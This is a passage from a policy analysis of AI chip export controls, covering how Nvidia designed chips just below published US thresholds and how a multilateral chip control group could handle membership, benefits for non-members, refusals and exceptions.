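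### What Nvidia did with a published limit

Another drawback of exact published limits is that companies can design products just below them. Under the American rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits.

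By November 2022 Nvidia had a version of its chip for China, the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, according to Euronews (2022). Nvidia later made the same change to its more powerful H100 and sold the result as the H800. Neither change lowered the chip's processing score.

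The slower connection limited the chips less than the rule's designers had hoped. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that American officials concluded such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the limit on data exchange. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a regular licence for China if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's processor area in square millimetres, so a chip scoring 1,600 would need a licence if its area was about 270 square millimetres or less. Officials probably added this test to cover small modern chips that a buyer could use in large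 numbers, without covering old or gaming chips. A lower band began at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and carried a lighter requirement; Export Compliance Daily sets out this band in full.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Regular licence under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
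| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 change, and its score was just under 2,400. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and later reversed that decision.

Keeping the limits secret would probably not have helped. Nvidia could not have obeyed a limit it did not know, and once told the limit, it could have designed chips below it as before. The US government did tell Nvidia by private letter in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence. That works when officials already know the product and its only seller. It would be much harder with dozens of companies in several countries, and it would leave customs officers in non-member states unable to recognise a controlled chip.

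A vaguer public rule, under which officials judged each new chip, would be harder to design around, but a company might spend years on a product before learning whether it could sell it. The 2023 revision was a better remedy because it measured something closer to what makes a chip useful. Companies can still design around a published limit, a risk the NSG also accepts by publishing its 600-hertz limit for frequency inverters.

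### Who can join, and what outsiders get

Wolf and Weinstein's entry conditions would give an applicant something definite to work towards, which Namibia lacks at the NSG. The conditions would mean little unless the group admitted states that met them. Majority voting on admissions would stop one member from excluding a qualified state for unrelated reasons, as Türkiye has excluded Cyprus. Members could keep the consensus rule for the control list, because the Netherlands, for example, would be unlikely to let others outvote it on ASML's exports.

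If the criteria are stated, a rival could also meet every technical condition and qualify, which some members would not want. If members intend to keep China out whatever it does, they should say so in the criteria. That would be blunt, but it would give China an answer, which it has waited 22 years to get from the MTCR.

States that follow a group's rules without joining it need a better reward than NSG adherents get, and for chips the obvious reward is easier access to them. The American rule of 2023 offered something like this. In most of the newly covered countries, officials were to presume approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A group could go further by promising any government that enforced matching controls a licensing decision within a fixed time and a chance to comment on changes to the control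 list.

A government might take the chips and then break its promises. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could let a state leave the agreement with the shared assets, and CERRE notes that chips sold abroad often reach China. Suppliers would still have some protection, because a buyer that broke its promises would lose access to the next generation of chips.

### Refusals and exceptions

Explaining a refusal helps an honest buyer correct whatever worried the supplier, but it can also help a smuggler disguise the next order, and it may reveal intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says American law generally bars it from releasing licensing information unless release is in the national interest, partly to protect companies' confidential business information. These are good reasons to keep individual files closed, but officials can still tell the buyer's government in confidence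 what kind of risk they saw, or publish the number of refusals for each destination, as Britain does.

The 2008 waiver for India suggests that members should expect other states to treat any exception as a precedent. Pakistan asked for the same terms before the NSG had voted. Governments also compare their treatment on chips. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to their second-tier status under the American framework of 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

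A chip group could therefore agree and publish the conditions for an exception before deciding which countries met them. This would make some useful deals harder, since governments often grant exceptions for strategic reasons and do not want to extend them to everyone. Members could also write conditions that only a friendly state could meet. But they would have to defend those conditions in public, and a third Gulf state that wanted what G42 and Humain received would know which security measures to put in place.
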